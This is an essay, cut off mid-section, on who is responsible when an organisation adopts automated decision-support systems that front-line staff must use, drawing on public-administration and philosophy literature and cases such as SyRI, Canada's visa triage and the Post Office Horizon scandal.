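# Responsibility for automated decision support when those who adopt it are not those who act on it

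## How part of a decision comes to be automated, and by whom

Decision support is software that scores, ranks or recommends while a person formally makes the decision. Employers use it on job applicants, lenders on borrowers, and public bodies in welfare, policing and criminal sentencing. In *Computer Says No*, an article on responsibility inside organisations, Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) write that staff usually keep final responsibility for their decisions but in most cases have no say in whether or how their employer introduces such a system.

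For example, a caseworker in an employment office might be deciding whether to give an unemployed man a place on a retraining course. Before they have said much, her screen shows a score and a recommendation to refuse him. Head office chose the system without involving the counter staff, who can't see how the score is produced. She thinks he would do well on the course, and she can override the recommendation if she types in a reason, but other people are waiting. Her signature will be on the letter whatever she decides.

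That signature distinguishes decision support from full automation, in which the software issues the decision and an official looks at the case only if something goes wrong or somebody complains. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch speeding fines work this way. A roadside camera photographs the number plate, police clerks enter the data, and a central agency's computers turn them into a fine and send it out. An official considers the circumstances only if the driver appeals.

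Large agencies often run both arrangements at once. In their follow-up chapter *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report that computers at the Dutch Social Insurance Bank decided 77% of child benefit applications in 2014. Civil servants decided the rest, either because the system had flagged possible fraud or because the case had a foreign element and the database held too little about it. Computers also decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that the Dutch file each year. So even an official who works through a file by hand may have received it because of a sorting rule that somebody else wrote.

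### The people behind the recommendation

The adopter, who may be a minister, an agency head or a manager, decides whether to have the system and, later, whether to keep it. Adopters usually also decide what the system is for, and a system meant to shorten queues will differ from one meant to find the people who most need help. They tend to be less involved between adopting the system and deciding whether to keep it. *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (2024), which deals with public-sector projects, places the decision-makers of public organisations mainly at procurement and deployment, and cites earlier research in which power over the design had moved to developers.

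Developers, whether in-house or at a vendor, turn the adopter's aim into something a computer can calculate. They choose which data to use and what the system predicts. If the law uses a vague term, they have to define it, and somebody has to decide which scores count as low and which as high. Many of these seemingly technical choices determine who gets what.

Next, a project team or a layer of middle managers has to fit the system into the working day. They decide when the score appears, whether the caseworker sees it before she has formed her own view, and how much time she has for each file. They also decide how hard it is for her to override the system, that is, to depart from its recommendation. Requiring a written justification to a supervisor makes an override harder than requiring one click, even though her formal right to disagree is the same in both designs.

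Front-line staff decide the individual case. They also decide, more often than outsiders realise, what to type into the system, which gives them some influence over its output. Adensamer and colleagues stress that someone who used to assess files now has to check the suggestions of a program she may only partly understand, and that her employer expects her to get through more of them.

An evaluator, such as an internal quality team or an outside auditor, judges whether the system does what the adopter wanted and whether it treats some groups worse than others. Adensamer and colleagues list evaluation as a separate task, alongside system security and data maintenance.

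The affected person, here the man across the desk, decides least. He can supply information and object to the result. Often he is also expected to check his own records for mistakes. The Dutch agencies that Zouridis and colleagues studied rely on citizens to report such errors, although the correction procedure does not always work. Retroactive corrections were especially hard to make in those systems.

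Many public sector workers, however, adopt AI tools themselves. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries in March 2025. In the EU group, 65% used generative AI, meaning tools such as ChatGPT that produce text or images, but only 19% said that their organisation had adopted AI. The respondents came from an online recruitment panel and do not represent the public workforce of any country, so the gap between the two figures is more reliable than either figure alone.

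They mostly use these tools for emails and paperwork, though, and least of all for work directly with the public. Decision-support systems were much less common than chatbots in the same survey. Between 25% and 32% of respondents in Britain, the EU and the United States had used one, compared with 62% in South Africa. When a caseworker asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter, she chooses both the tool and the words, so it is fairly clear that she is responsible for the letter. But she cannot by herself install a scoring system that runs on her agency's records.

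Staff may still have the smaller choice of whether to consult an available tool. Yu and Talwalkar (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, call this "decision-maker adoption". They interviewed experts in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, and found that adoption depends partly on how people see the AI and partly on the consequences they expect for themselves. The caseworker in the employment office does not have this choice, because the score appears whether she wants it or not.

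### Discretion at the counter

Such a system takes over some or all of the discretion of front-line staff, which is the room that rules leave them to judge a case for themselves. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, draw on a 1969 definition of discretion that covers inaction as well as action. For example, a police officer who stops a speeding driver and lets him off with a warning has used discretion just as much as one who writes the ticket.

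In *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the American political scientist Michael Lipsky (1969) called the holders of this power street-level bureaucrats. He defined them as public employees who deal with citizens constantly, have considerable independence on the job, and can greatly affect those citizens' lives. His examples were police officers, teachers and lower-court judges. He saw their independence as wider than discretion in the strict sense, because an official's manner towards a client can also do good or harm.

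Lipsky was interested mainly in the conditions in which officials work. They are short of time and information. A police officer who breaks up a bar fight may have no chance to find out who started it, and so arrests both men. Big-city judges with tens of thousands of cases a year set bail and pass sentence without knowing much about the defendant. Officials also face conflicting expectations, because the public wants them to treat everybody alike and to treat each case on its merits. They cope by developing routines and shortcuts that let them decide quickly and worry less about whether they decided well. Much of the decision therefore already followed rules of thumb before computers were introduced.

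Lipsky concluded from this in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that when thousands of officials decide by routine who gets a benefit and who gets a fine, their routines are the policy, regardless of the statute. That made discretion a constitutional worry as well as a practical one, because nobody had elected these officials and few people could check them.

The old arrangement had faults too. Bovens and Zouridis describe the Dutch student grants office before computers, when officials knew many applicants and sometimes rang them to ask how their studies were going. The same officials might give a girl a smaller grant than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. On occasion the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. The discretion that let officials give applicants individual attention also let them make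 arbitrary decisions, so a manager has good reason to want to standardise such an office.

### From the counter to the designer's desk

The grants office also shows how a decision becomes automatic piece by piece. Bovens and Zouridis, both scholars of public administration, trace the process over three decades. In the mid-1960s the first computers stored student records and printed the letters. To print standard letters, the office needed standard categories of decision, and once it had those it could standardise the assessment and then the collection of data. By the early 1980s officers could only accept or reject what the computer proposed. They were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but Bovens and Zouridis write that in practice they "merely pressed a button".

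A new Student Finance Act in 1986 set out the assessment in great detail, and form processors replaced the officers who had allocated the grants. The form processors typed in what students had written, and the computer made the decision. Ten years later, students were starting to enter the data themselves, and the form processors were beginning to disappear too. Bovens and Zouridis call these three kinds of organisation street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracies, and compare them roughly as follows.

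| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computers | Supportive | Leading | Decisive |
| Human part in single cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Backbone of the organisation | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Legal rules | Open, with ample discretion | Detailed, with little discretion | Detailed, with no discretion in carrying them out |

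The caseworker who sees the score on her screen belongs in the middle of the three columns. Bovens and Zouridis suspected, in a note, that this arrangement might be the worst of the three, because one study of expert systems had found most errors where the software gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too heavily.

Bovens and Zouridis mainly claim that discretion has moved to the people who build the system. Somebody still has to decide what the law means when it is vague, and in a system-level bureaucracy the designers, legal policy staff and IT experts do so while they write the software. Bovens and Zouridis regard them as the new street-level bureaucrats, even though they never meet a client. The student grants system, for example, contained a reading of the rules on travel expenses that an administrative court later rejected. A designer who misreads a rule gets every file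 wrong, whereas an old-style officer would have got only his own files wrong. Adensamer and colleagues draw the same contrast for discrimination, calling the prejudice of individual officials "retail bias" and a slant that a system applies to every case "wholesale bias".

According to Bovens and Zouridis, nobody openly decided that power should move in this way. Politicians and administrators approved changes to the rules and investments in computers one after another, but there was never an explicit debate about whether the whole transformation was desirable.

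Their thesis covers only large "decision-making factories", agencies that handle thousands of cases under a legal framework, and it fits best where the law already has an if/then structure that programmers can copy. They left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Zouridis and colleagues report later studies that only partly support the thesis. Inspectors whose work moved onto computers behaved strategically and kept some of their discretion. Two Dutch case studies found that discretion had stayed with operational staff but had become harder to see.

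Other researchers think that software can give officials more discretion by relieving them of routine work and providing better information. Goldsmith and Yang conclude that AI mostly redistributes discretion between levels of government. One of their examples is SALER, which the regional government of Valencia uses to look for financial irregularities in public purchasing. It raises alerts, which civil servants treat as a starting point and are free to interpret or dismiss. SALER is very different from the button in the grants office, yet both would count as decision support, so one can tell very little from that label about how much of the decision a person still makes.

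Formal authority has not moved either. Zouridis and colleagues point out that designers and data analysts work under the powers of ministers and top managers, who must approve each new application or link between databases before it is used. Yet in both agencies they studied in detail, child benefits and income tax, the decision rules had become so entangled with decades-old software that even the IT experts could hardly isolate them. A minister who approves such a system is a little like the caseworker, in that both must sign off on something they can see little of.

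### When the person at the screen trusts too much or too little

How much a caseworker's signature adds depends on what she does with the system's advice, and psychologists have named some of the ways this goes wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's wrong advice without looking for other evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use the term slightly more broadly, for over-reliance on an automated system despite contradictory information. Complacency means not watching a system closely enough, typically because the user assumes that all is well. It can do damage even when the system gives no advice, such as when the system misses a case it should have flagged. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, regard the two as overlapping and trace both to where people direct their attention.

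Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, people's habit of choosing a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm even when the algorithm is more accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015).

All of these terms describe a fault in the person using the system. The caseworker is called biased or complacent if she accepts a recommendation that wrongly denies the man from the warehouse his place on the course, and averse if she overrules a sound one. But the adopter decided that she would receive recommendations, and people she has never met decided what went into them and how much time she would have to question them. The people who choose to automate are therefore not the people who must answer for each case, which leaves open who is responsible for what.

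## Who answers to whom for a decision

Suppose the caseworker accepts the recommendation and refuses the man his place on the retraining course, and the refusal turns out to be wrong. He had worked in a warehouse for two years through a temp agency. The agency filed his records under a code the system could not read, so the system counted those years as unemployment and gave him a low score. He wants somebody to answer for the mistake.

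In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, co-author of the study of the Dutch student grants office, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens kept the definition narrow because people also use "accountable" loosely, as praise for being roughly fair or responsive, and they disagree about what earns that praise. It is much easier to check whether an official has to appear before a tribunal.

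### One wrong refusal, part by part

The actor can be a person or an organisation. The caseworker signed the refusal, but the employment office sent it, and several other people helped produce the score. Outsiders often cannot work out who contributed what, which is known as the problem of many hands. Bovens describes four ways in which forums deal with it. They can treat the whole organisation as one actor, as courts often do. They can call the person at the top to account, who takes the blame in public and deals with subordinates in private. They can pick any member to answer for everybody, which Bovens thinks is hard to reconcile with modern ideas of guilt except in small bodies such as cabinets. Or they can judge each person by their own contribution, as medical tribunals do. He considers this last approach the most morally adequate, but someone would have to trace the warehouse records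 back through the agency, the developers and the project team.

The forum is whoever can demand the account, such as a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist. It need not be the actor's boss. For example, a court can question the employment office even though the court did not assign the office its work.

The next duty is to explain and justify the decision. The caseworker can truthfully say that the score was low and that she saw no reason to doubt it. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, discuss a similar case, in which a poorly trained public servant ranks job candidates with rating software that is unsuitable for the post. She gives her honest reasons, but they argue that no reasonable person should be satisfied with those reasons. They add that blaming or punishing her would not achieve accountability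 either.

The forum must also be able to ask questions and reach a judgement. An agency that publishes its source code informs the public but has not yet answered to anyone, because no particular forum has examined what it did. Bovens therefore regards transparency as only a precondition of accountability. He also separates accountability from consultation, which happens before a decision and involves no judgement of anyone's conduct.

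Finally, the actor may face consequences. Bovens prefers this word to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no formal power to punish but can still get people their money back, and because a forum may also reward good conduct. The definition requires only that consequences be possible, and the forum need not impose them itself. For example, an audit office exposes waste, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the head of the agency. In the case of the man from the warehouse, the likely consequences are a new decision for him and perhaps a note on the caseworker's file.

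### Accounts for the life of a system

So far we have considered only a single refusal, but the mistake started earlier, when somebody decided which employment codes the system should read. Maranke Wieringa extended Bovens's definition to cover such choices in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (2020), a review that collected 242 articles and drew mainly on 93 of them. Under her definition, several actors must each account for their own part of a system. She groups them as decision makers, developers and users, and sorts the questions they must answer by stage of the system's life.

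Before anyone writes code, somebody has to explain what the system is for, whom it will affect, and which alternatives the organisation rejected. During design and testing, somebody has to explain how the system works, how accurate it is, how much discretion its users will have, and whether they can dispute its output. After launch, somebody has to check whether the system still does what its designers specified and whether their assumptions still hold. Without such checks, software can lock in one reading of the law for as long as the agency uses it.

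Someone could have found the warehouse error at any of these stages. A planner might have asked whether the data covered temp workers, a tester might have tried some of their records, and an evaluator might have noticed that caseworkers kept overriding temp workers' scores. The caseworker joined only at the end. Wieringa reports an argument from the literature that developers are more accountable the more choices they withhold from users. That argument seems to apply equally to an adopter who sets the cut-off score centrally.

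Some of this is hard to reconcile with Bovens, who treats accountability as looking back on conduct, though he allows that a parliament may make ministers justify their position before a negotiation. The difficulty mostly disappears if the conduct is the choice of system, because once the agency has signed a contract, that choice is in the past and a forum can ask about it. But an assessment that an agency completes and files before launch would still fail Bovens's test if nobody could question it.

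Wieringa calls the result a "networked account", in which each actor answers for a part and can shift blame to the others. She therefore asks organisations to specify each actor, their role and the part of the system they must answer for. She also warns that a detailed account of every system would be too burdensome, and suggests concentrating on systems that substantially affect individuals.

### Responsibility, and what a manager can hand down

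Responsibility is a different idea from accountability, although English speakers often swap the words and several languages, including French, German and Dutch, have no separate word for accountability. In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsibility" and illustrated them with a sea captain. The captain is responsible for the safety of his ship, which is role responsibility. He gets drunk and is responsible for the loss of the ship, though he says the storm was responsible. Both claims are about causal responsibility. Doctors find him responsible for his actions, meaning that he can understand and control what he does, which Hart called capacity responsibility. The fourth sense is liability, which a court establishes when it holds the captain responsible. People may also hold him morally liable.

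In the employment office, the caseworker is responsible in some of these senses but not clearly in all of them. Her role makes her responsible for assessing applicants. The unreadable code was causally responsible for the low score, as the storm might have been for the shipwreck, and her decision to accept the score was partly responsible for what followed. She has the capacity Hart had in mind, because she is a sane adult who can reason about what she does, even though she cannot see inside the system. These facts don't settle whether she is liable, and philosophers disagree about whether blame requires control.

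Peter Cane argues in *Role Responsibility* (2016) that role responsibility rests on authority and power, not on mental or physical capacity. If he is right, the agency head who had the authority to install the system has a responsibility for installing it that no caseworker has, even one who understands computers well. Cane also divides Hart's concept of liability into three parts: attribution, accountability and liability proper. A forum could therefore attribute the refusal to the caseworker and hear her account of it without holding her liable.

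*Accountability and responsibility defined* (McGrath and Whitty, 2018) offers a simpler distinction for organisations. Responsibility is the obligation to perform a task satisfactorily, and accountability is the liability to ensure that somebody does so. Adensamer and colleagues, who build on these definitions, explain that a manager can delegate responsibility but usually cannot delegate accountability that comes from the law or the organisation's own rules.

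For example, the head of the agency may have a legal duty to see that retraining places go to the people who qualify. She can delegate the decision about who qualifies to caseworkers, who then also become accountable, answering to their supervisors for how they make it. But she still answers to the minister if they do it badly.

Software cannot be held responsible, so when a system takes over part of an assessment, a person must remain responsible for that part. Loi and Spielkamp treat automation as delegation by a human to a machine, and in their ideal case the human keeps full responsibility because the machine only carries out the human's aims. When an agency gives part of a caseworker's job to a scoring system, it is the agency that delegates, not the caseworker, so by the same reasoning the agency should answer for how the system does that part. If the agency's procedures name only the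 caseworker, the agency has made her responsible for a calculation that she did not make and cannot check.

### The forums on each side

The caseworker and the adopter answer to different people for different things. The table lists the most likely forums for each.

| Forum | Who answers | Usual question | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Caseworker | Did she follow procedure and keep up with her files? | Correction, a poor appraisal, discipline |
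| Appeal body | The agency, for the caseworker's decision | Do the law and the facts support this refusal? | A new decision |
| Professional regulator | Caseworker, if her profession has one | Did she meet professional standards? | A warning, loss of her licence |
| Budget authority | Agency head or minister | Is the system worth its cost? | Less money, or money with conditions |
| Auditor | Agency head | Does the system work, and did the agency buy it properly? | A critical report that others may act on |
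| Parliament | Minister | Should the government use this system at all? | A change in the law, a call to resign |

The upper three forums mostly examine individual case files, while the lower three examine whole programmes. The man from the warehouse can start an appeal himself, but he can only hope that an auditor or a member of parliament takes an interest. Loi and Spielkamp make the same point about an employee of a public body that used software to help decide to refuse him a promotion. He may have a right to an explanation from the human resources department, but not from the boss who pressed the department to use the software.

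The caseworker has no better access to the adopter than he does. In a parliamentary system, as Bovens describes it, voters delegate power to parliament, parliament to ministers, and ministers to civil servants, and each group accounts to the one that delegated power to it. Voters therefore only receive accounts, and the officials who carry out policy, such as the caseworker, only give them. She must justify an override to the managers who installed the system, but nothing in this chain obliges them to justify the installation to her.

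Auditors could make up for some of this by questioning adopters on the public's behalf, which Loi and Spielkamp regard as a legitimate, indirect form of public accountability. But after examining 16 sets of guidelines on public-sector AI, they concluded that the debate needed more clarity about what auditors have a right to see and what an audit is for. For example, an auditor who checks only whether the system met its budget will not find the missing employment code.

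### How far an appeal can reach

An appeal would probably correct the man's own case, because his payslips would show the appeal body that he had been working. The appeal body would have little reason to ask why the agency had bought a system that misreads temp workers' records, and usually no power to make the agency stop using it. The next temp worker would get the same low score, and if he did not appeal, the refusal would stand. The claim that appeals seldom address the choice of system is therefore based on the limits of what appeal bodies may decide, not on a count of cases.

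In exceptional cases, an appeal can depend on how the designers interpreted the law when they built the software. A Dutch court, for example, rejected the interpretation of the travel expense rules built into the student grants system. Such a ruling affects every file to which the agency applied the same rule, but it doesn't change the rest of the system.

In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully or whether the rules it relies on are lawful. From 2015, Dutch municipalities used SyRI, a system that combined government records to pick out people on benefits for fraud investigation. The data protection authority and the Council of State had criticised the plan, but both chambers of parliament had let it through without a debate. A coalition of civil society groups and individuals requested documents, received too little to judge the system by, and sued the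 state in 2018. In February 2020 the court held that the legislation behind SyRI conflicted with the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights and was not binding, and the government did not appeal.

SyRI therefore shows that a court can stop a system, but doing so took five years, an organised group of claimants and a human rights argument. The judges reviewed the legislation and left politicians to decide whether such a system was desirable. Parliament could have asked that question at the start. It had the power to do so and had been warned, but it used its position as a forum poorly.

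Public inquiries can question the adopters in person. Australia's royal commission into Robodebt, a scheme that used automated calculations to raise unlawful debts against people on benefits, heard evidence from former ministers and senior officials. It reported in 2023, more than three years after the government abandoned the method. Such inquiries usually follow large scandals, so a few wrong refusals at one employment office would be unlikely to lead to one.

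### Canada's visa queue

Adopters might be more accountable for their choice of system if they had to explain it in advance. Canada's federal government requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire, for automated decision systems. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares one such assessment with what visa applicants wrote online.

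The system sorts visitor visa applications from outside Canada by complexity and automatically finds some routine applicants eligible. Only immigration officers refuse applications, and they make the final decision on every one.

To study the government's side, Das and colleagues analysed the assessment and a peer review of the system by the National Research Council, a federal research body. The assessment has 65 questions about risks and 41 about how the department reduces them, but only nine of the 65 need a long written answer. To study the applicants' side, they collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit communities about Canadian immigration, the oldest from June 2021. They used software to group the posts into 42 topics, then read and coded by hand the posts in the three topics specifically about visitor visas, which made up about 5% of the total.

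They found three asymmetries between the official account and the applicants' experience. The epistemic asymmetry is about who understands the decision. The reviewers praised the model, a decision tree, for its transparency, and the department described it as easy to explain. Yet many supporting documents are not public, and applicants had to compare refusal letters and guess at thresholds. One wrote that an officer had refused a friend a transit visa for insufficient funds, although the friend had reported 1,500 Canadian dollars for a layover of about four hours in Canada.

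The jurisdictional asymmetry concerns where people apply from. The official documents describe one procedure for everyone, but applicants wondered whether their passport, an American visa or the choice of visa office would make a difference. The assessment mentions bias testing for gender but contains little about nationality. The posts show that applicants suspected nationality mattered and had no way to find out, but they cannot show that it affected anyone's result.

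The third asymmetry, which the researchers call temporal-relational, concerns waiting. The department rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". But applicants wrote about job offers, weddings and births. After an earlier refusal, one wanted her parents with her for the birth of a baby due in November. Another reported that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390.

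This is thin evidence about the system itself. Das and colleagues do not treat Reddit users as representative, and 5% of the posts is only about 160. The posts do not show whether the triage caused a particular delay, which might equally have come from the number of applications or from security checks. The researchers did not follow any appeals, so the study does not show how often an appeal addresses the choice of a system.

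An adopter can give an account that never reaches the affected person. The National Research Council questioned the department's methods and suggested trying more complex models. The department replied that it preferred decision trees because they were easier to explain. In Bovens's terms, the department was an actor answering a forum, the council. But the council reviewed mainly the modelling, and the applicants took no part in the exchange.

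A refused applicant who challenges the decision will get the officer's reasons. The department keeps the triage rules from officers so that the system does not sway their judgement. This protects the applicant from automation bias, but it also means the officer cannot explain why the file went into a particular queue. An applicant who is still waiting has even less recourse, because there is no refusal yet to appeal.

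## Whether people can be responsible for what they do not control

When the caseworker refused the man from the warehouse, she could not see that the system had failed to read his employment code, and she could not have repaired it if she had. Blaming her for the mistake seems unfair. Adensamer and colleagues explain why it would be, and put the principle in one sentence: "Responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making." They do not number their steps, but the argument comes to this:

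1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if she could understand and change what produced it.
2. Front-line staff often can neither examine nor alter the system they work with.
3. So staff in that position cannot bear final responsibility for the system's errors.

Under the first premise, an employee needs enough skill and information to question how the system reached its result, and permission to act on her doubts. To support the second premise, Adensamer and colleagues point out that an employer might not train staff to check the program's suggestions. The caseworker then has less influence over the decisions she signs, but as much responsibility for them as before. Their clearest example is discrimination. An employer can normally hold an employee to account for discriminating illegally, but they contend that he cannot do so if he told her to use a system that discriminates and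 gave her no means of examining the model or its data.

The conclusion applies only to the system's errors. If the caseworker loses the file or mistypes a date of birth, the argument does not excuse her.

### Controlling the decision but not the tool

One objection to the first premise is that the caseworker did control what mattered. The score was only a recommendation. She could have typed in a reason and given the man his place, and no refusal would have gone out without her signature. People are responsible for many things they do with tools they could not build or repair. A driver who follows his satnav the wrong way down a one-way street, for example, still has to pay the fine.

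The driver, though, could see from a road sign that the satnav was wrong, without knowing anything about satellites. The caseworker was in his position only if she had similar evidence, such as payslips in the file, or ten minutes to ask the man what he had been doing for two years. If she had nothing but the score, she could override it only by guessing, and caseworkers who overrode scores at random would probably make more mistakes than the system does.

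The objection therefore succeeds against one version of the premise. Adensamer and colleagues deny ultimate responsibility to an employee who is not authorised to "counteract or make the necessary changes in" the system, a condition that can be read in two ways. If it is enough that she can counteract a bad recommendation, many caseworkers qualify, at least on paper. If she must be able to change the system itself, hardly any caseworker is ever responsible, not even one who notices a plain mistake and signs anyway.

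Adensamer and colleagues' own article contains evidence that staff can catch errors in a system they cannot change. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied call workers who screened reports of possible child maltreatment with a system that was accidentally producing faulty scores. Adensamer and colleagues report that the workers made reasonable choices about which scores to overrule, presumably because they knew enough about the families to tell when a score did not fit.

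The first premise would also excuse too many people if it required an understanding of the software. Adensamer and colleagues cite fieldwork in which even professionals who worked with such models struggled to see how they functioned. The agency head who bought the system could then plead ignorance, just as the caseworker can. But the agency head could have delayed the launch or paid for a test on temp workers' records, even with no understanding of the code. A better first premise would be that a person deserves blame for an outcome only if she had a fair chance to notice a problem and could have done something about it. The argument still works with this premise, but it now excuses only staff who had no such chance, and identifying them requires looking at the particular workplace.

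A doctor routinely acts on blood tests she did not run and scans from a machine she could not repair, and if she chooses the wrong treatment, the choice is still hers. One can regard the output of an AI system as one more test result. The doctor has examined the patient, knows which results would be surprising, and can order a second test. She may also lose her licence if she is careless. On this view, she remains responsible, so no responsibility gap arises. A responsibility gap is a harm for which somebody should answer although nobody meets the conditions for being held responsible.

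This is persuasive as long as the doctor forms her own opinion. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, write that doctors would need to confirm an AI system's conclusions by their own deliberation, unless they were content to become its "handmaidens". Hospitals may not allow time for this. Sparrow and Hatherley think that hospitals may well use any time saved to treat more people, because care is harder to measure than the number of patients treated. A doctor with four minutes per patient would then be responsible for a check that her employer has given her no time to make.

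The medical argument also leaves out whoever bought the system. If a hospital installs software that misses tumours in one group of patients, the manager who chose it without testing it on that group is at fault, but this does not make a doctor who should have spotted one of those tumours any less responsible.

### Ignorance that is somebody's fault

An opponent can accept the second premise and ask why the staff know so little. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He doesn't know that the treatment is dangerous, but few people would excuse him entirely, because he would have known if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal.

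A caseworker can be like that doctor. Perhaps she skipped a training session where the employment office explained that records from temp agencies often fail to load. She honestly believed the score when she signed the refusal, but she is partly to blame for believing it.

This works only if the caseworker had an earlier chance to learn about the fault and some reason to try. Front-line staff seldom see test results or the vendor's documents, so many never had that chance. The people who commissioned the system usually did, because they could have asked how it handled temp workers before they accepted it. The objection is sound, but it applies more to adopters than to caseworkers.

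There is also a practical argument for holding staff responsible regardless of what they could know, which is that caseworkers may check scores properly only if they expect trouble over every mistake. Adensamer and colleagues cite research in which people who felt accountable for their decisions examined them more thoroughly and were less prone to automation bias. But checking helps only with mistakes that a check can find, so an employer could get the same benefit by asking caseworkers to account for how they checked, without making them answer for errors that no check would have revealed.

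### Taking the job, and leaving it

The caseworker freely accepted a post at the employment office in which she signs decisions, and she draws a salary for it. If she distrusts the system, she can refuse to use it, complain to her supervisor or resign. Hart's sea captain became responsible for his ship in much the same way.

The captain, however, knew he was taking command of a ship. Many caseworkers took their posts before the system existed, and Adensamer and colleagues expect that an employer who introduces one will often change the job without saying so. Agreeing to assess applicants does not amount to agreeing to vouch for software.

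Refusing or resigning would not give her much control over the outcome either, because a colleague would sign the next letter. She would avoid taking part herself, but she would lose her income. That seems too much to demand over a score that is occasionally wrong, though it might not be if she knew that the system was doing serious harm.

Telling a supervisor is much easier. An email takes five minutes, and the people who can change the system may have no other way of learning about the fault. A caseworker who notices a pattern of bad scores and tells nobody has failed at something within her control. If she does report it, her supervisor can no longer say that he didn't know.

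### Three clerks and one wrong score

Suppose three clerks in different offices each refuse a similar applicant. In each case, the system has given the man the same low score after counting his two years of warehouse work as unemployment. Anna signs the refusal without opening the file. Ben reads the whole file, but it contains only the system's summary, and nothing in it looks odd. Carla knows the score is wrong because she has seen the fault before, but her office forbids clerks to depart from the score.

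They are clearly not equally to blame, though the original argument would treat them alike because none of them can examine or alter the system. Ben did his job and is not to blame. He may still feel bad when he learns what happened, and he ought to help put it right because it is his case.

Anna was careless, but if she had opened the file, she would have found only what Ben found, and the man would still have been refused. In the late 1960s, an English court dealt with a similar problem in *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*. A casualty doctor had sent a night watchman home without examining him, and the watchman died of arsenic poisoning. The judge found that the doctor had been negligent but that the hospital was not liable for the death, because an examination would not have saved the watchman. Similarly, Anna is to blame for not reading the file, but hardly for the refusal.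 Her supervisor has good grounds to discipline her, and they would be just as good if the score had been right.

Carla understands the mistake better than the other two, but she has no authority to correct it. She has to follow the score even if her screen labels it a recommendation, so the managers who forbade her to depart from it made the decision. She can still tell her supervisor, and she can tell the man to appeal and bring his payslips. If she does neither, she is more to blame than Ben, who also did neither, because she knew about the mistake. If the letter states that the man has been out of work for two years, she also has a reason not to sign it, even if a colleague then will, because she knows the statement is false.

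So Anna is responsible for not looking, and Carla would be responsible for keeping quiet, but neither is responsible for the misread code. That fault is the same in all three offices, and so is the failure to test for it. Most real clerks are somewhere between Ben and Carla, since an office can permit overrides and still make them slow or risky.

### Liability without blame

A lawyer might reply that all this is about blame, and the law sometimes makes people pay for harm that was not their fault. An employer is usually liable for damage an employee negligently causes at work, even if the employer chose and trained him carefully. If an employer can be liable for something she did not control, it is not obvious why a caseworker should be exempt.

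The reply refutes the first premise as a general claim about liability. But the usual reasons for liability without fault are that victims should be compensated and that the cost should fall on whoever profits from the activity and can insure against its risks. Those are reasons to make the agency pay for its system's errors rather than the caseworker, who neither profits from the system nor can insure against those errors.

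In 2019 an English judge decided a very similar question about people who ran post offices. Their contract made them liable for losses however they arose, and they had to keep their accounts on a computer system they could not inspect.

### Horizon

That system, Horizon, is accounting software that records a branch's transactions and calculates how much cash and stock the branch should have. It is not AI, and it is not decision support in the ordinary sense, because it does not recommend anything. It is still a useful test of the argument from control, because one organisation chose it and thousands of other people had to work with it and pay for its mistakes.

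The British Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in about September 1999 and had finished by early 2002, according to the first volume of the report of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams. The supplier was ICL Pathway, which later became part of Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who run branches under contract and often inside their own shops, had to use Horizon. Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.3) "Common Issues"*, did not criticise the Post Office for requiring this, since a large organisation could hardly computerise its accounts branch by branch.

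Horizon sometimes showed a shortfall, meaning that a branch seemed to have less money or stock than it should. Under the older of two standard contracts, a subpostmaster had to make good losses caused by his own negligence, carelessness or error, as well as losses caused by his assistants. For his own conduct, the contract therefore required fault, much as Adensamer and colleagues would want. The newer contract, which the Post Office used from 2011, made him liable for any loss of cash or stock unless it resulted from a crime by an outsider that he could not have prevented with reasonable care.

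The older contract made subpostmasters liable for shortfalls only if they were at fault, but in practice it protected them much less than its wording suggests, because the Post Office treated the disputed Horizon figure as proof of fault. It held that a shortfall on Horizon was real money missing, and that a subpostmaster who could not prove otherwise had to pay. Some paid out of their own pockets although they did not believe they had made a mistake.

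Subpostmasters were badly placed to prove anything about their shortfalls. About 550 people sued the Post Office, and the court heard six of them as lead claimants. All six said they had tried to investigate their shortfalls but could not, partly because of how Horizon worked and partly because of how the Post Office behaved. When Alan Bates, who had IT experience, asked for more training, the Post Office told him he was not entitled to any. The Post Office said it had investigated the shortfalls of another claimant, Mrs Stubbs, but Fraser found that this investigation seemed to consist only of Fujitsu's assertion that there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

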